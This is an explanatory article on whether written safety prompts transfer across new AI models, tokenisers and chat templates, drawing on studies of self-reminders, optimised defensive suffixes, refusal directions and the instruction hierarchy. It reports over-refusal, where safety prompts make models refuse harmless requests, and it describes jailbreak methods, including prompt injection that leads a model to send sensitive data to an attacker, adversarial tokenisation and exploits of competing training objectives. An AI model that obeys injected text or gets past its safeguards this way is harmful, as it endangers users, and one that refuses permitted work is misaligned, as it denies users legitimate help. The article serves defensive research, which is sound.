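# Safety prompts and changing AI models: why written guardrails may not carry over to new architectures, tokenisers and modalities

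## What a safety prompt is and what it means for one to transfer

A safety prompt is an instruction in ordinary language that a developer adds to an AI language model's input to keep the model from giving harmful output or taking harmful actions. It is one kind of guardrail, the general term for any measure with that aim. A developer can write one without retraining the model or having access to its internals. Most are written by hand. *The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers who write production safety instructions this way and keep adjusting the wording until the model refuses harmful requests without refusing too many harmless ones.

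Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant on a model rented from a provider. Its developer spends two weeks writing safety rules and testing each version on that model, and ends up with a paragraph that works well. Some months later, the provider replaces the model with a newer one. The paragraph stays the same, but the developer has tested it only on the old model. If the paragraph keeps its effect on the new model, it transfers.

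There is some reason to doubt that a safety prompt will transfer from one model to another. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports 220,000 trials of phishing detection, with 11 models and 10 ways of prompting them. The same instruction raised the false alarm rate by between 2.6 and 65 percentage points, depending on the model.

### The basic terms

A program called the tokeniser cuts text into tokens, often words or pieces of words, which a language model then processes. In the standard account, given in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given all the tokens so far, and builds its answer one token at a time. The model receives the developer's rules as tokens in the same sequence as the user's message.

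Developers usually put the rules in the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation and sets the model's role. The chat template separates this text from the user's words with markers that show whether text comes from the system, the user or the model itself. A marker can be as simple as a label with the word "system" in front of the rules. Ordinary users normally cannot write these markers, and Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, count them and the system prompt among the few parts of the input that an attacker cannot change. Tokenisers and chat templates differ between model families, so a safety prompt can reach a new model in a different form even when nobody has edited its text.

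A jailbreak is user input designed to get output the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions for the model in material it reads, such as a web page. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model tricked into sending sensitive information to a malicious address, in which case the user may be the victim.

Researchers score both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the forbidden output or action:

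attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

An attack success rate can change greatly depending on what counts as a success. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, scored 38,947 responses in two ways. The average success rate was 51.3% under a keyword check, which counts an attack as successful if the answer has at least ten characters and no stock refusal phrase. It was 22.6% when a language model judged whether each answer gave substantive help. Two attack success rates are therefore comparable only if the same judge scored the same attacks.

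A model can get a low attack success rate by refusing every request, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A common example is refusing to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process (a running program), as if the question were about violence.

### Kinds of prompt-level defence

The simplest safety prompt is a plain rule. Dherin and colleagues tested a single sentence that tells the model to be helpful, honest and harmless and to refuse dangerous, toxic or unethical requests. On Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, adding the sentence roughly halved the attack success rate, from 26.53% to 13.81%. It also raised over-refusal, the share of harmless requests the model refused, from 11.59% to 19.59%.

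Meta's Llama 2 originally had a longer rule of this sort. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter chat model of 92% with no system prompt, 82% with one that asks only for helpfulness, and 51% with the original safety prompt, as judged by GPT-4. (A second judge, Llama Guard, gave 95%, 93% and 74%.) Meta dropped the original prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Adding more rules to a system prompt may also lead models to omit relevant clauses, according to analyses cited in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026).

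A self-reminder, introduced by Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, places safety text before and after the user's message. The opening sentence is a request to act responsibly and avoid harmful or misleading content, and the closing sentence begins "Remember, you should be a responsible ChatGPT". When Xie and colleagues kept only one of the two sentences, the defence was weaker, and the closing sentence alone did worst. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) uses the same wording, including the name ChatGPT, as a baseline on three diffusion language models, which are unrelated to ChatGPT and fill in masked positions over several passes.

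Example refusals are short exchanges in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. The developer places one or more of them before the user's message to show the model how to respond. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, take harmful requests from an existing dataset and collect a safety-trained model's refusals. One or two examples were enough in their tests, and against one automated attack they reduced the attack's success rate on Llama-2 from 21% to 0%. Wei and colleagues call the method "model-agnostic", meaning that a developer can add the examples to any conversational model without changing its parameters. Their effectiveness can still differ from model to model.

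The remaining kind comes out of automatic search. Zhou and colleagues start with an arbitrary string of 20 tokens attached to the user's request and improve it in two alternating steps. They look for the jailbreak that does best against the current string, then replace tokens in the string so as to make a refusal more probable under that jailbreak. In symbols, they look for the suffix s that minimises

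−log p(refusal | request under the worst jailbreak found, s)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to a refusal. They ran 500 rounds of this on Llama-2-7B and then attached the finished suffix to other models as well. Nothing in the procedure rewards the string for making sense. *Beyond the Prompt* prints one such suffix next to the self-reminder, and it is a jumble of brackets, typesetting commands and stray words, with "language seems scary" somewhere in the middle.

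Search can also produce readable prompts. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 criticise and rewrite reminders over several rounds, and the result worked better than their handwritten reminder. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) mentions Defensive Prompt Patch, which searches for a suffix that a person can interpret. Dherin and colleagues also trained safety instructions as lists of numbers that go straight into the model in place of tokens and correspond to no text.

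Plain rules, reminders and example refusals are thus readable text, while a searched prompt may be readable text, a meaningless token string or bare numbers. The usual labels hide this. A survey, *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), files the self-reminder and the suffix of Zhou and colleagues together under "prompt optimization". For transfer the difference is likely to matter, because a sentence in English has a meaning that any capable model has learned, whereas the search fitted the token string to the reactions of one model in particular. That is an argument from how people make these prompts, though, and only measurement can settle it. (Guard models, which are separate models trained to classify inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe, are not prompts and raise other questions.)

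### Measuring transfer

Helm and colleagues observe that researchers design and validate most jailbreak defences on a single model. For their own study of how defences carry over between models that behave alike, they needed a definition of success, and theirs is simple enough for general use. Take the defence that gave the lowest attack success rate on the old model, put it on the new model, and calculate

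transfer = rate of the new model without the defence − rate of the new model with it

A result of 30 percentage points means that 30 fewer of every 100 attacks succeed on the new model when it has the old defence. Zero means the defence makes no difference, and a negative result means more attacks succeed with it than without it.

The subtraction is needed because the defended rate alone can be very misleading. In a hypothetical version of the customer-service example, 60% of attacks on the old model succeed without the safety paragraph and 15% succeed with it, so the paragraph lowers the rate by 45 points. On the new model, 4% succeed without the paragraph and 3% with it. The new model already refuses nearly all the attacks, so the paragraph lowers the rate by only one point. In a test of 100 attacks, that is a single attack, which could easily be chance. A developer who measured only the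 defended rate would see it fall from 15% to 3% and could wrongly conclude that the paragraph had transferred well.

Real results can mislead in the same way. With the suffix that Zhou and colleagues optimised on Llama-2-7B, GPT-4's attack success rate was 0% against a set of handwritten jailbreaks and 6% against an automated attack. Without the suffix, the rates were 0% and 50%. The suffix therefore lowered the rate by 44 points on the automated attack but made no difference on the handwritten jailbreaks, even though the final rate there was lower. Similarly, no safety prompt could have lowered the success rate of Helm and colleagues' attacks on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it was already 0.000 without a defence.

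A small difference on a safe model is weak evidence against the prompt, since there were few successful attacks to prevent. Also calculating the share of successful attacks that the prompt eliminates makes some of this visible. The self-reminder is a good example because Xie and colleagues tested it on four models with the same 580 attack prompts. The last two columns are calculated from their averages.

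| Model | Without reminder | With reminder | Points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% | 47.87 | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% | 15.35 | 77% |
| Vicuna | 86.69% | 69.62% | 17.07 | 20% |
| Llama-2 | 14.17% | 4.97% | 9.20 | 65% |

The reminder did well on GPT-4 and failed on Vicuna when judged by the defended rate, but it did slightly more for Vicuna when judged by points removed. The share removed again favours GPT-4, and it seems the most informative of the three figures here. The reminder stopped about three quarters of the attacks that worked on GPT-4 without it, but only a fifth of those that worked on Vicuna, a model whose makers had put no emphasis on safety training. The share is unstable, however, when the undefended rate is close to zero. In the invented example, the 25% share comes from a single attack. Any report of transfer should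 include both the undefended and defended rates, because neither the difference nor the share can replace them.

### Whether the prompt works, the model is safer, or the attackers have moved on

After a change of model, people tend to look only at the current attack success rate with all safeguards switched on. That rate can change because the safety prompt works better or worse than before, because the new model is more or less safe without any prompt, or because attackers have changed what they do.

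With a fixed set of attacks, the effects of prompt and model separate exactly:

fall in the defended rate = fall in the undefended rate + change in the prompt's contribution

In the invented example, the defended rate fell by 12 points. The undefended rate fell by 56, from 60% to 4%, and the prompt's contribution shrank by 44, from 45 points to one. A developer who sees only the 12-point fall cannot tell that the improvement came entirely from the model. The opposite can also happen. A good prompt can compensate for a new model that is less safe than the old one, and deleting the prompt as obsolete would then be a serious mistake.

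Attackers can raise the success rate even when the model and prompt stay the same, by using an adaptive attack, which is designed or adjusted to defeat the specific defence in place. When Zhou and colleagues let an automated attack take their suffix into account, its success rate against the defended Vicuna rose only modestly, from 16% to 20%. Xie and colleagues likewise found the self-reminder generally robust to two adaptive attacks of their own. However, both teams were testing defences they had invented, and a determined outsider could do at least as well as the few attacks they tried, and possibly better.

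Testing a new model with old attacks can also make it look safer than it is. Xie and colleagues collected jailbreaks from a public website, kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time against undefended ChatGPT, and then tested them on GPT-4 and other models. The attacks succeeded much less often against undefended GPT-4. This may well reflect better safety training, but part of the gap could arise because the jailbreaks were selected for their success against ChatGPT, not GPT-4. Separating the two explanations requires attacks made for the newer model.

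A developer can test whether a prompt works on the new model by running that model with and without the prompt. Testing whether the new model is safer than the old one also requires the old model, and providers withdraw old models. Helm and colleagues note that some of the versions they tested are already gone. A developer who never recorded the old model's undefended rate may be unable to measure it later.

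## How a written instruction changes a model's behaviour

The rules in a safety prompt affect a language model's answer only by changing the probabilities of the tokens it produces next. No separate program checks the answer against the rules or blocks one that breaks them. Whether the rules will have the same effect in another model depends on the steps that lead from the words of the prompt to a refusal.

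### From words to a refusal

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a standard model processes the rules and the request once they have become one sequence of tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector. Because the system prompt comes first, every token of the request can pick up information from the safety rules. After the last layer, the vector at the final position sets the probabilities for the first token of the answer. A refusal often starts at that first token, with a word like "Sorry".

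The vectors inside the model's layers, called hidden states, together form its internal representation of the request. A safety prompt could change this representation in a way that leads to more refusals, either by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones or by making it more likely to refuse in general.

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested both ideas on eight open chat models with about seven billion parameters each: Llama 2, Code Llama, Vicuna, Orca 2, two versions of Mistral and two of OpenChat. All are now several generations old. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of questions that shared a verb, such as a harmful one about constructing a false narrative and a harmless one about constructing a sturdy bridge. The resulting 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions were similar in form and length, so the models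 had little but content to tell them apart by.

Researchers ran each question without a safety prompt and with each of three: Llama 2's official prompt, a shortened version of it, and Mistral's official prompt. Each time, they recorded the hidden state at the last input token and plotted it in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They also sampled 20 answers per question to see how often the model refused.

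Harmful and harmless questions already lay in largely separate regions of the plot without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably separate them further. Instead, the prompt moved both groups, usually towards the region where refusals were more frequent. The models could already distinguish the two kinds of question, and the prompt mostly made them more likely to refuse.

Because harmless questions moved as well, some were refused. With its official prompt, Llama 2 refused 21% of the harmless questions, up from 4% without a prompt. It had complied with none of the harmful questions even without the prompt, so on this test the prompt increased unnecessary refusals without making the model safer.

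### A check on newer models

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, reached a similar conclusion from behaviour alone. Their 13 models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say "yes". Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

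d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily overall.

For example, suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. With a safety prompt, it refuses 90% and 20%. The prompt has lowered c from 0.22 to −0.22, so the model refuses more requests of both kinds, but d′ is still 2.12, so the model is no better at telling them apart.

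The researchers wrote system prompts with eight priorities, such as refusing unsafe requests, answering directly or asking for clarification, each at three levels of detail. The choice of priority accounted for about 29% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% for d′. In all 13 models, prompts that put refusal first gave a lower c than prompts that put answering first. More detailed prompts also made the models more likely to refuse, but did not reliably improve d′. The choice of model had by far the strongest influence on d′.

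The evidence is much better for the ten open models than for the three proprietary ones, which the researchers tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. Still, the two studies agree despite using very different methods. A developer should not expect a well-written safety prompt to add much to a model's existing ability to recognise harm.

### What later work on refusal directions found

A vector often called the refusal direction describes the movement towards refusal. It is the average hidden state for a set of harmful requests minus the average for a set of harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding this vector to a model's hidden states makes the model refuse harmless requests, while removing it suppresses refusals of harmful ones. A single direction therefore seemed to control refusal.

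Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several independent directions in a model's activations that control refusal, rather than just one, and cone-shaped regions in which every direction controls it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including refusals on safety grounds and replies to questions that lack necessary information. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

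However, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on behaviour. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased its refusal. So the internal structure is more complicated than researchers thought in 2024, but pushing a model towards refusal still makes it refuse more harmless requests.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers a reason why models refuse some harmless requests more often than others. Safety training uses harmful requests that also contain innocent material, such as ordinary events or pleas for help, and models learn to refuse in response to that material too. They are much more likely to refuse harmless requests whose hidden states are close to those of these learned triggers. A safety prompt probably also causes models to refuse these requests before other harmless ones, although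 the study did not test this.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction in a model's hidden states for harmfulness and another for refusal. To tell the two apart, they followed a harmless request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse when it receives the request without the question.

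The researchers' post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* locates the harmfulness signal at the last token of the user's request and the refusal signal at the template tokens that follow it. In their 2024 study, Zheng, Yin and colleagues measured only the last input token, where the refusal signal is strongest, so they could have missed an improvement in recognising harm at an earlier token. However, a large improvement should have raised d′ in Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, and they found no consistent rise.

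None of these directions is common to all models. Joad and colleagues had to choose a layer for each of their three models, and used layer 20 for Gemma-2-9B, layer 16 for Llama-3-8B and layer 14 for Qwen-7B. The size of the effect also differs. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions generally increased refusals, by a large amount in Llama and a smaller amount in Gemma. If adding a refusal direction affects models differently, a safety prompt that shifts a model along that direction is likely to as well.

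### Replacing the words with trained vectors

Zheng, Yin and colleagues designed Directed Representation Optimization (DRO) to move harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it, which written prompts had failed to do. DRO starts with an ordinary safety prompt and adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

DRO first estimates how the hidden state x at the last input token relates to refusal. It compresses x to four dimensions, written g(x), and fits

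f(x) = w · g(x) + b

to the observed refusals. A higher f(x) means that refusal is more likely, and w gives the refusal direction. Let x₀ be the hidden state with the original prompt and x₁ the hidden state with the adjusted one. Training then minimises

−log σ(f(x₁) − f(x₀)) for a harmful request

−log(1 − σ(f(x₁) − f(x₀))) for a harmless request

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first expression gets smaller as the adjusted prompt makes refusal more likely, the second as it makes refusal less likely. A further term penalises changes to the hidden state outside the four dimensions. Without it, the models' ordinary answers became noticeably worse.

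The 200 questions from the earlier experiment were enough for training. On AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests, the eight models complied on average with 49.4% of requests without a safety prompt, 10.3% with Llama 2's written prompt and 1.4% with the trained vectors. Refusals of new harmless questions also fell, from 7.1% with the written prompt to 2.0% with the trained vectors.

The researchers then looked up the closest real token to each trained vector to convert the improved prompts back into text. By one measure of distance, 18 of the 24 prompts matched their original text exactly, and the other six differed slightly. The improvement came from adjustments too small to change the wording, so it can't be copied into another model as text. DRO has to fit its vectors to each model's hidden states separately. A developer can try the written prompt on other models, although it is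 weaker.

### Why a system prompt outranks a user

A safety prompt is of little use if a user can cancel it by asking. Models learn in training to prioritise the developer's text over the user's, a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. The chat template's markers alone do not make them do this. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed teaching the hierarchy with artificial examples in which instructions from different sources conflict.

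Models vary greatly in how well they have learned the hierarchy. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, measured this with IHEval, a benchmark in which the system and user instructions agree in some cases and conflict in others. They also tried adding a reminder to the system prompt that it takes precedence. They then trained each model on about 7,200 examples, half of them with conflicts. In one conflicting example, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted passages and the user asks for no special formatting. All the scores below are for models that reason before answering.

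| Model | Instructions agree | Instructions conflict | Conflict, with reminder | Conflict, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.86% | 32.08% | 34.34% | 57.21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.52% | 34.81% | 46.48% | 63.48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.33% | 40.65% | 47.83% | 66.04% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93.63% | 71.08% | 90.96% | 92.50% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 49.22% | 20.15% | 19.98% | 38.28% |

The three Qwen3 models followed instructions well, but got most cases wrong when the instructions conflicted. Adding a reminder of which instructions come first raised the newer Qwen3.6's score by about 20 points but had no effect on Phi-4-mini, a small model that Microsoft optimised for mathematics. Such a reminder evidently helps only a model that can already act on it.

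Stronger models handle such conflicts better, but they still sometimes break the rules. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues cite OpenAI's own results on a 2026 test of realistic conflicts between user requests and higher-priority rules. GPT-5 Thinking followed the rules in 89% of cases and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Developers therefore cannot assume that even a major laboratory's model will always follow the system prompt.

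### Safety decisions in the chat template

The chat template also matters for safety. It normally places a few fixed tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer, including the marker that opens the model's turn. Leong and colleagues call this the template region. Its tokens are the same for every request, but as the model processes them, attention brings in information from all the text before them.

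Leong and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests of equal length on six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. When a request was harmful, attention at the final input position shifted from the request to the template region. To test whether this shift mattered, the researchers replaced hidden states from a harmful request with those from a harmless one. The models became much more likely to comply when the replacement was made in the template region than when it was made in the request itself. The models seem to rely on a summary of the request that forms in the template region, and the researchers argue that this makes them easier to jailbreak.

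Other work also links safety behaviour to the tokens between the request and the model's reply. Zhao and colleagues observed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports strong safety signals at the tokens that introduce the model's turn in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models. All this evidence comes from open models, since outsiders cannot inspect the hidden states of proprietary ones.

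A safety prompt pushes the model towards refusal, but part of the mechanism lies outside the prompt's text, because the refusal forms at tokens in the model's template, which the developer did not write. Other model families use different template tokens, and their safety training may have tied refusal to those tokens more or less strongly. None of these studies measured whether a stronger tie makes safety prompts work better or worse.

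### Two ways safety training fails

A safety prompt draws on what a model learned in safety training, so it probably inherits the gaps in that training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for these gaps, and both remain useful.

They call the first one "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and these aims can conflict. A jailbreak can exploit this by making a refusal look like a failure to follow an innocent instruction. Zhao and colleagues' findings fit this explanation, because some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the refusal signal to the model's representation of harm, making them harder to separate.

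The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training that comes before it. A model can therefore interpret requests in forms that its safety training never included, such as unusual encodings, and answer them without the usual caution.

Attacks built on these two ideas against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests the researchers tried. The GPT models had only the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", so the result is about safety training, not safety prompts.

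A safety prompt should help more with competing objectives than with mismatched generalisation. It adds an instruction that favours refusal, which will influence a model that gives system instructions high priority. But if the model fails to represent a strangely encoded request as harmful, a general push towards refusal will make it refuse that request only by making it refuse many harmless ones too. This is an inference from the mechanism, and the size of the difference is unknown.

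Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt also argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. More capable models understand more kinds of input, so mismatched generalisation becomes more likely unless safety training expands as well. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A safety prompt cannot meet that need by itself, because its text stays the same while the model's abilities grow.

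### An effect of the prompt and model together

If this account is right, a safety prompt's effect depends on the model as well as the prompt, so a developer cannot measure it once and rely on the result after changing models. The effect varies with how well the model recognises harm, how close it already is to refusing and how it ranks its instructions, none of which the prompt's author controls.

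Zheng, Yin and colleagues' short safety prompt reduced compliance with harmful questions from 27% to 3% on the second version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model, but only from 65% to 55% on the first version.

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues found similarly mixed results with a longer set of rules against offensive language and dangerous advice. On a collection of adversarial harmful requests, the rules lowered the attack success rate of Qwen3-8B from 86.70% to 70.45%. They hardly changed the rate for Phi-4-mini, which went from 90.70% to 90.20%, and they raised it for the newer Qwen3.6 from 29.65% to 37.30%.

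Some of the effect seems to carry over between models. In all 13 of Gupta and Tanwisuth's models, prompts that put refusal first made refusals more likely than prompts that put answering first. A developer who moves a safety prompt to a new model can reasonably expect it to shift behaviour in the same general direction. The size of the shift, and the number of harmless requests the model refuses as a result, could change with the tokeniser, the kind of input or the training, even if the wording stays the same.

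## What happens when the tokeniser changes

Developers usually copy a safety prompt word for word when they move it to a new model. If the new model has a different tokeniser, it receives the same words as different tokens. How much this matters depends on whether the prompt works through the meaning of its words or through the specific tokens the original model received.

### One string, many tokenisations

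Most language models use a tokeniser built by byte-pair encoding (BPE), the de facto standard according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026). BPE builds the vocabulary, a fixed list of the tokens a model can read, before the model's training begins. It starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size.

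Common words end up as one token, while rarer words stay split into several. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) gives an example from GPT-6.1, whose vocabulary has about 200,000 entries. "Meeting" is a single token, but its Swedish translation, "mötet", is two, "mö" and "tet".

The tokeniser cuts a new text by starting from single characters and applying the joins it learned, in the order it learned them. A given string always produces the same result, called the canonical tokenisation. Other cuts are possible because the vocabulary still contains many shorter pieces. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, point out that Llama 3's tokeniser cuts "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although the word could also be cut into "peng" and "uin", which are both in the vocabulary. The number of valid tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the string.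 Models are normally trained only on the canonical tokenisation.

A model that comes with a new tokeniser was trained on text split by that tokeniser, so ordinary text reaches it in a familiar form. This differs from a non-canonical tokenisation, which is unfamiliar to the model because it splits text in a way the model's tokeniser normally would not. Experiments with non-canonical tokenisations show how strongly a model's behaviour can depend on token boundaries, but they do not show what happens to a safety prompt in a normal upgrade.

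### Requests in unfamiliar pieces

Geh and colleagues found that safety training centres on canonical tokenisations, but models also understand other ones. A model may therefore answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse if the request is split into unfamiliar tokens. This is a case of mismatched generalisation, in which a model understands inputs that its safety training does not cover.

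An obvious remedy is to train models on many tokenisations of the same text. Steger, Li and colleagues tested this in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), starting from an existing method called StochasTok, which repeatedly picks a token at random and replaces it with two shorter tokens that spell the same thing. A setting called α fixes the number of splits as a fraction of the text's length in tokens, so with α = 0.1 a text of 100 tokens gets ten splits.

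StochasTok favours some tokenisations over others and can't produce some at all. In one of the researchers' examples, "re", "vol" and "ution" are all tokens, so they are a valid tokenisation of "revolution". But StochasTok can't produce it by repeatedly splitting tokens in two, because neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token. The researchers therefore designed two alternatives. StochasTok-Uni chooses evenly among all the ways to cut a token into a given number of pieces. Uniform-K chooses evenly among all tokenisations of the whole text that are a given number of changes away from the canonical one, including those that cross the original token boundaries.

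In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, on 10,000 questions about the letters inside words, with each question in ten random tokenisations. They then tested the model on canonical and random tokenisations. The table gives the results for the lightest random splitting, α = 0.1.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy, canonical | Loss on random tokenisations |
|---|---|---|
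| Canonical only | 94.0% | 29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 94.8% | 11.7 points |
| StochasTok-Uni | 94.8% | 8.8 points |
| Uniform-K | 93.8% | 4.8 points |

Heavier splitting during training reduced the loss further. The benefit was larger when the researchers searched for the most damaging tokenisation of each question. Accuracy then fell from 94% to 6.1% for the model with canonical training, but only to 69.6% for one trained with Uniform-K. Training on random tokenisations barely reduced ordinary accuracy and did not slow the finished model.

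Questions about letters probably exaggerate the problem, since token boundaries hide the information needed to answer them. With the larger Llama-8b and no further training, random tokenisations lowered accuracy by 13.6 points on the letter questions but by only 1.9 to 7.4 points on six tests of general knowledge and reasoning. These prompts contained ten solved examples. When the examples were also randomly tokenised, accuracy on randomly tokenised letter questions rose from 70.3% to 81.7%. Changing the prompt alone can therefore recover some of the loss, though it helped only mildly against the worst-case tokenisations.

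Steger and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a different tokenisation can change a model's output, for a simplified model with one layer:

γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d / (d − 1))² · C₁C₂ · √k

Here γ is an upper bound on the worst change in output, averaged over inputs. W stands for the weights that turn tokens into vectors, d is the length of those vectors, C₁C₂ reflects how strongly attention can amplify a small difference, and k is the number of changes to the tokenisation. The bound grows with the square root of k, so four times as many changes double it.

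The formula does not include the training method, so the theorem alone does not prove that training on random tokenisations helps. The link between the two is a measurement made after such training, in which different ways of splitting the same common tokens produced more similar vectors inside the model. This suggests that the model had become less sensitive to how the tokens were split.

All of these tests used question answering, and none measured refusals. Using random tokenisations in safety training would probably make refusals less dependent on the canonical tokenisation, but that is an extrapolation. The method requires training the model, so a developer who rents one cannot use it. It also keeps the vocabulary fixed, so it does not prepare a model or a safety prompt for a new tokeniser.

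### Recent changes of tokeniser

Major providers change tokenisers between releases. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that the same input could produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, found a larger increase for Anthropic's own Opus 4.7 system prompt, from 5,039 tokens with the old tokeniser to 7,335 with the new one, or 1.46 times as many.

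Claude Sonnet 5 followed in June with a similar tokeniser. Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, counted 1.42 times as many tokens as before for the English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 1.33 times as many for the Spanish, and almost the same number for the Chinese. A developer with safety prompts in several languages would find that the new tokeniser splits some of them very differently and others much as before. Moving to another provider can change the count even more. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* reports that one TypeScript file takes 681 tokens with the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and 1,178 with Claude's newest tokeniser.

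Anthropic described Opus 4.7's safety profile as similar to that of Opus 4.6. The new model resisted prompt injection better but was modestly more prone to giving overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances. Anthropic also told users to re-tune their prompts, explaining that Opus 4.7 takes instructions more literally, so prompts written for earlier models could produce unexpected results.

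None of this isolates the effect of the tokeniser. Opus 4.7 also had different abilities and used more tokens for reasoning at higher settings. Anthropic updated the system prompt of its own chat service at the same time, as Willison (2026) notes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. If a developer's safety prompt worked better or worse after the upgrade, any of these changes could be responsible.

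### Plain wording

A safety prompt in plain English should depend on the tokeniser less than any other kind of safety prompt. The new tokeniser splits the rules into its own canonical tokens, and the new model has learned from a vast amount of text what those tokens mean in combination, so a rule against revealing passwords means the same thing whether it takes up 12 tokens or 17.

This is an inference, because a limited literature search found no test of a safety prompt across a change of tokeniser alone. Tests on several model families cover more than one tokeniser and give it some support. For example, the self-reminder of Xie and colleagues stopped most of the jailbreaks that had worked on ChatGPT and Llama-2, but few of those that had worked on Vicuna. These models also differ in their training, so the results cannot show how much of the variation, if any, comes from token boundaries.

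The nearest evidence comes from a more drastic change. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converted Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model, to read text as bytes, the basic units in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes up one byte. The researchers then took the changes that instruction-following training had made to the original model's main layers and added them to the same layers of the converted model. Its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows written instructions, rose from 31.1% to 67.4%. The original model scored 66.9% after the same training.

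The model therefore followed instructions almost as well after the conversion from word pieces to bytes. However, its main layers still received units very similar to the old tokens. Bolmo groups bytes into patches before they reach those layers, and it was trained to place the patch boundaries where the old tokeniser would have put them. It also reuses the old tokeniser's vectors. In addition, IFEval does not test safety, and a model could follow formatting instructions as well as before while becoming worse at refusing.

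### Machine-optimised strings

A string found by automatic search is more vulnerable to a change of tokeniser, because a developer can transfer only its text to another model. The new tokeniser may split that text into different tokens from those the search selected, including some the search never tried.

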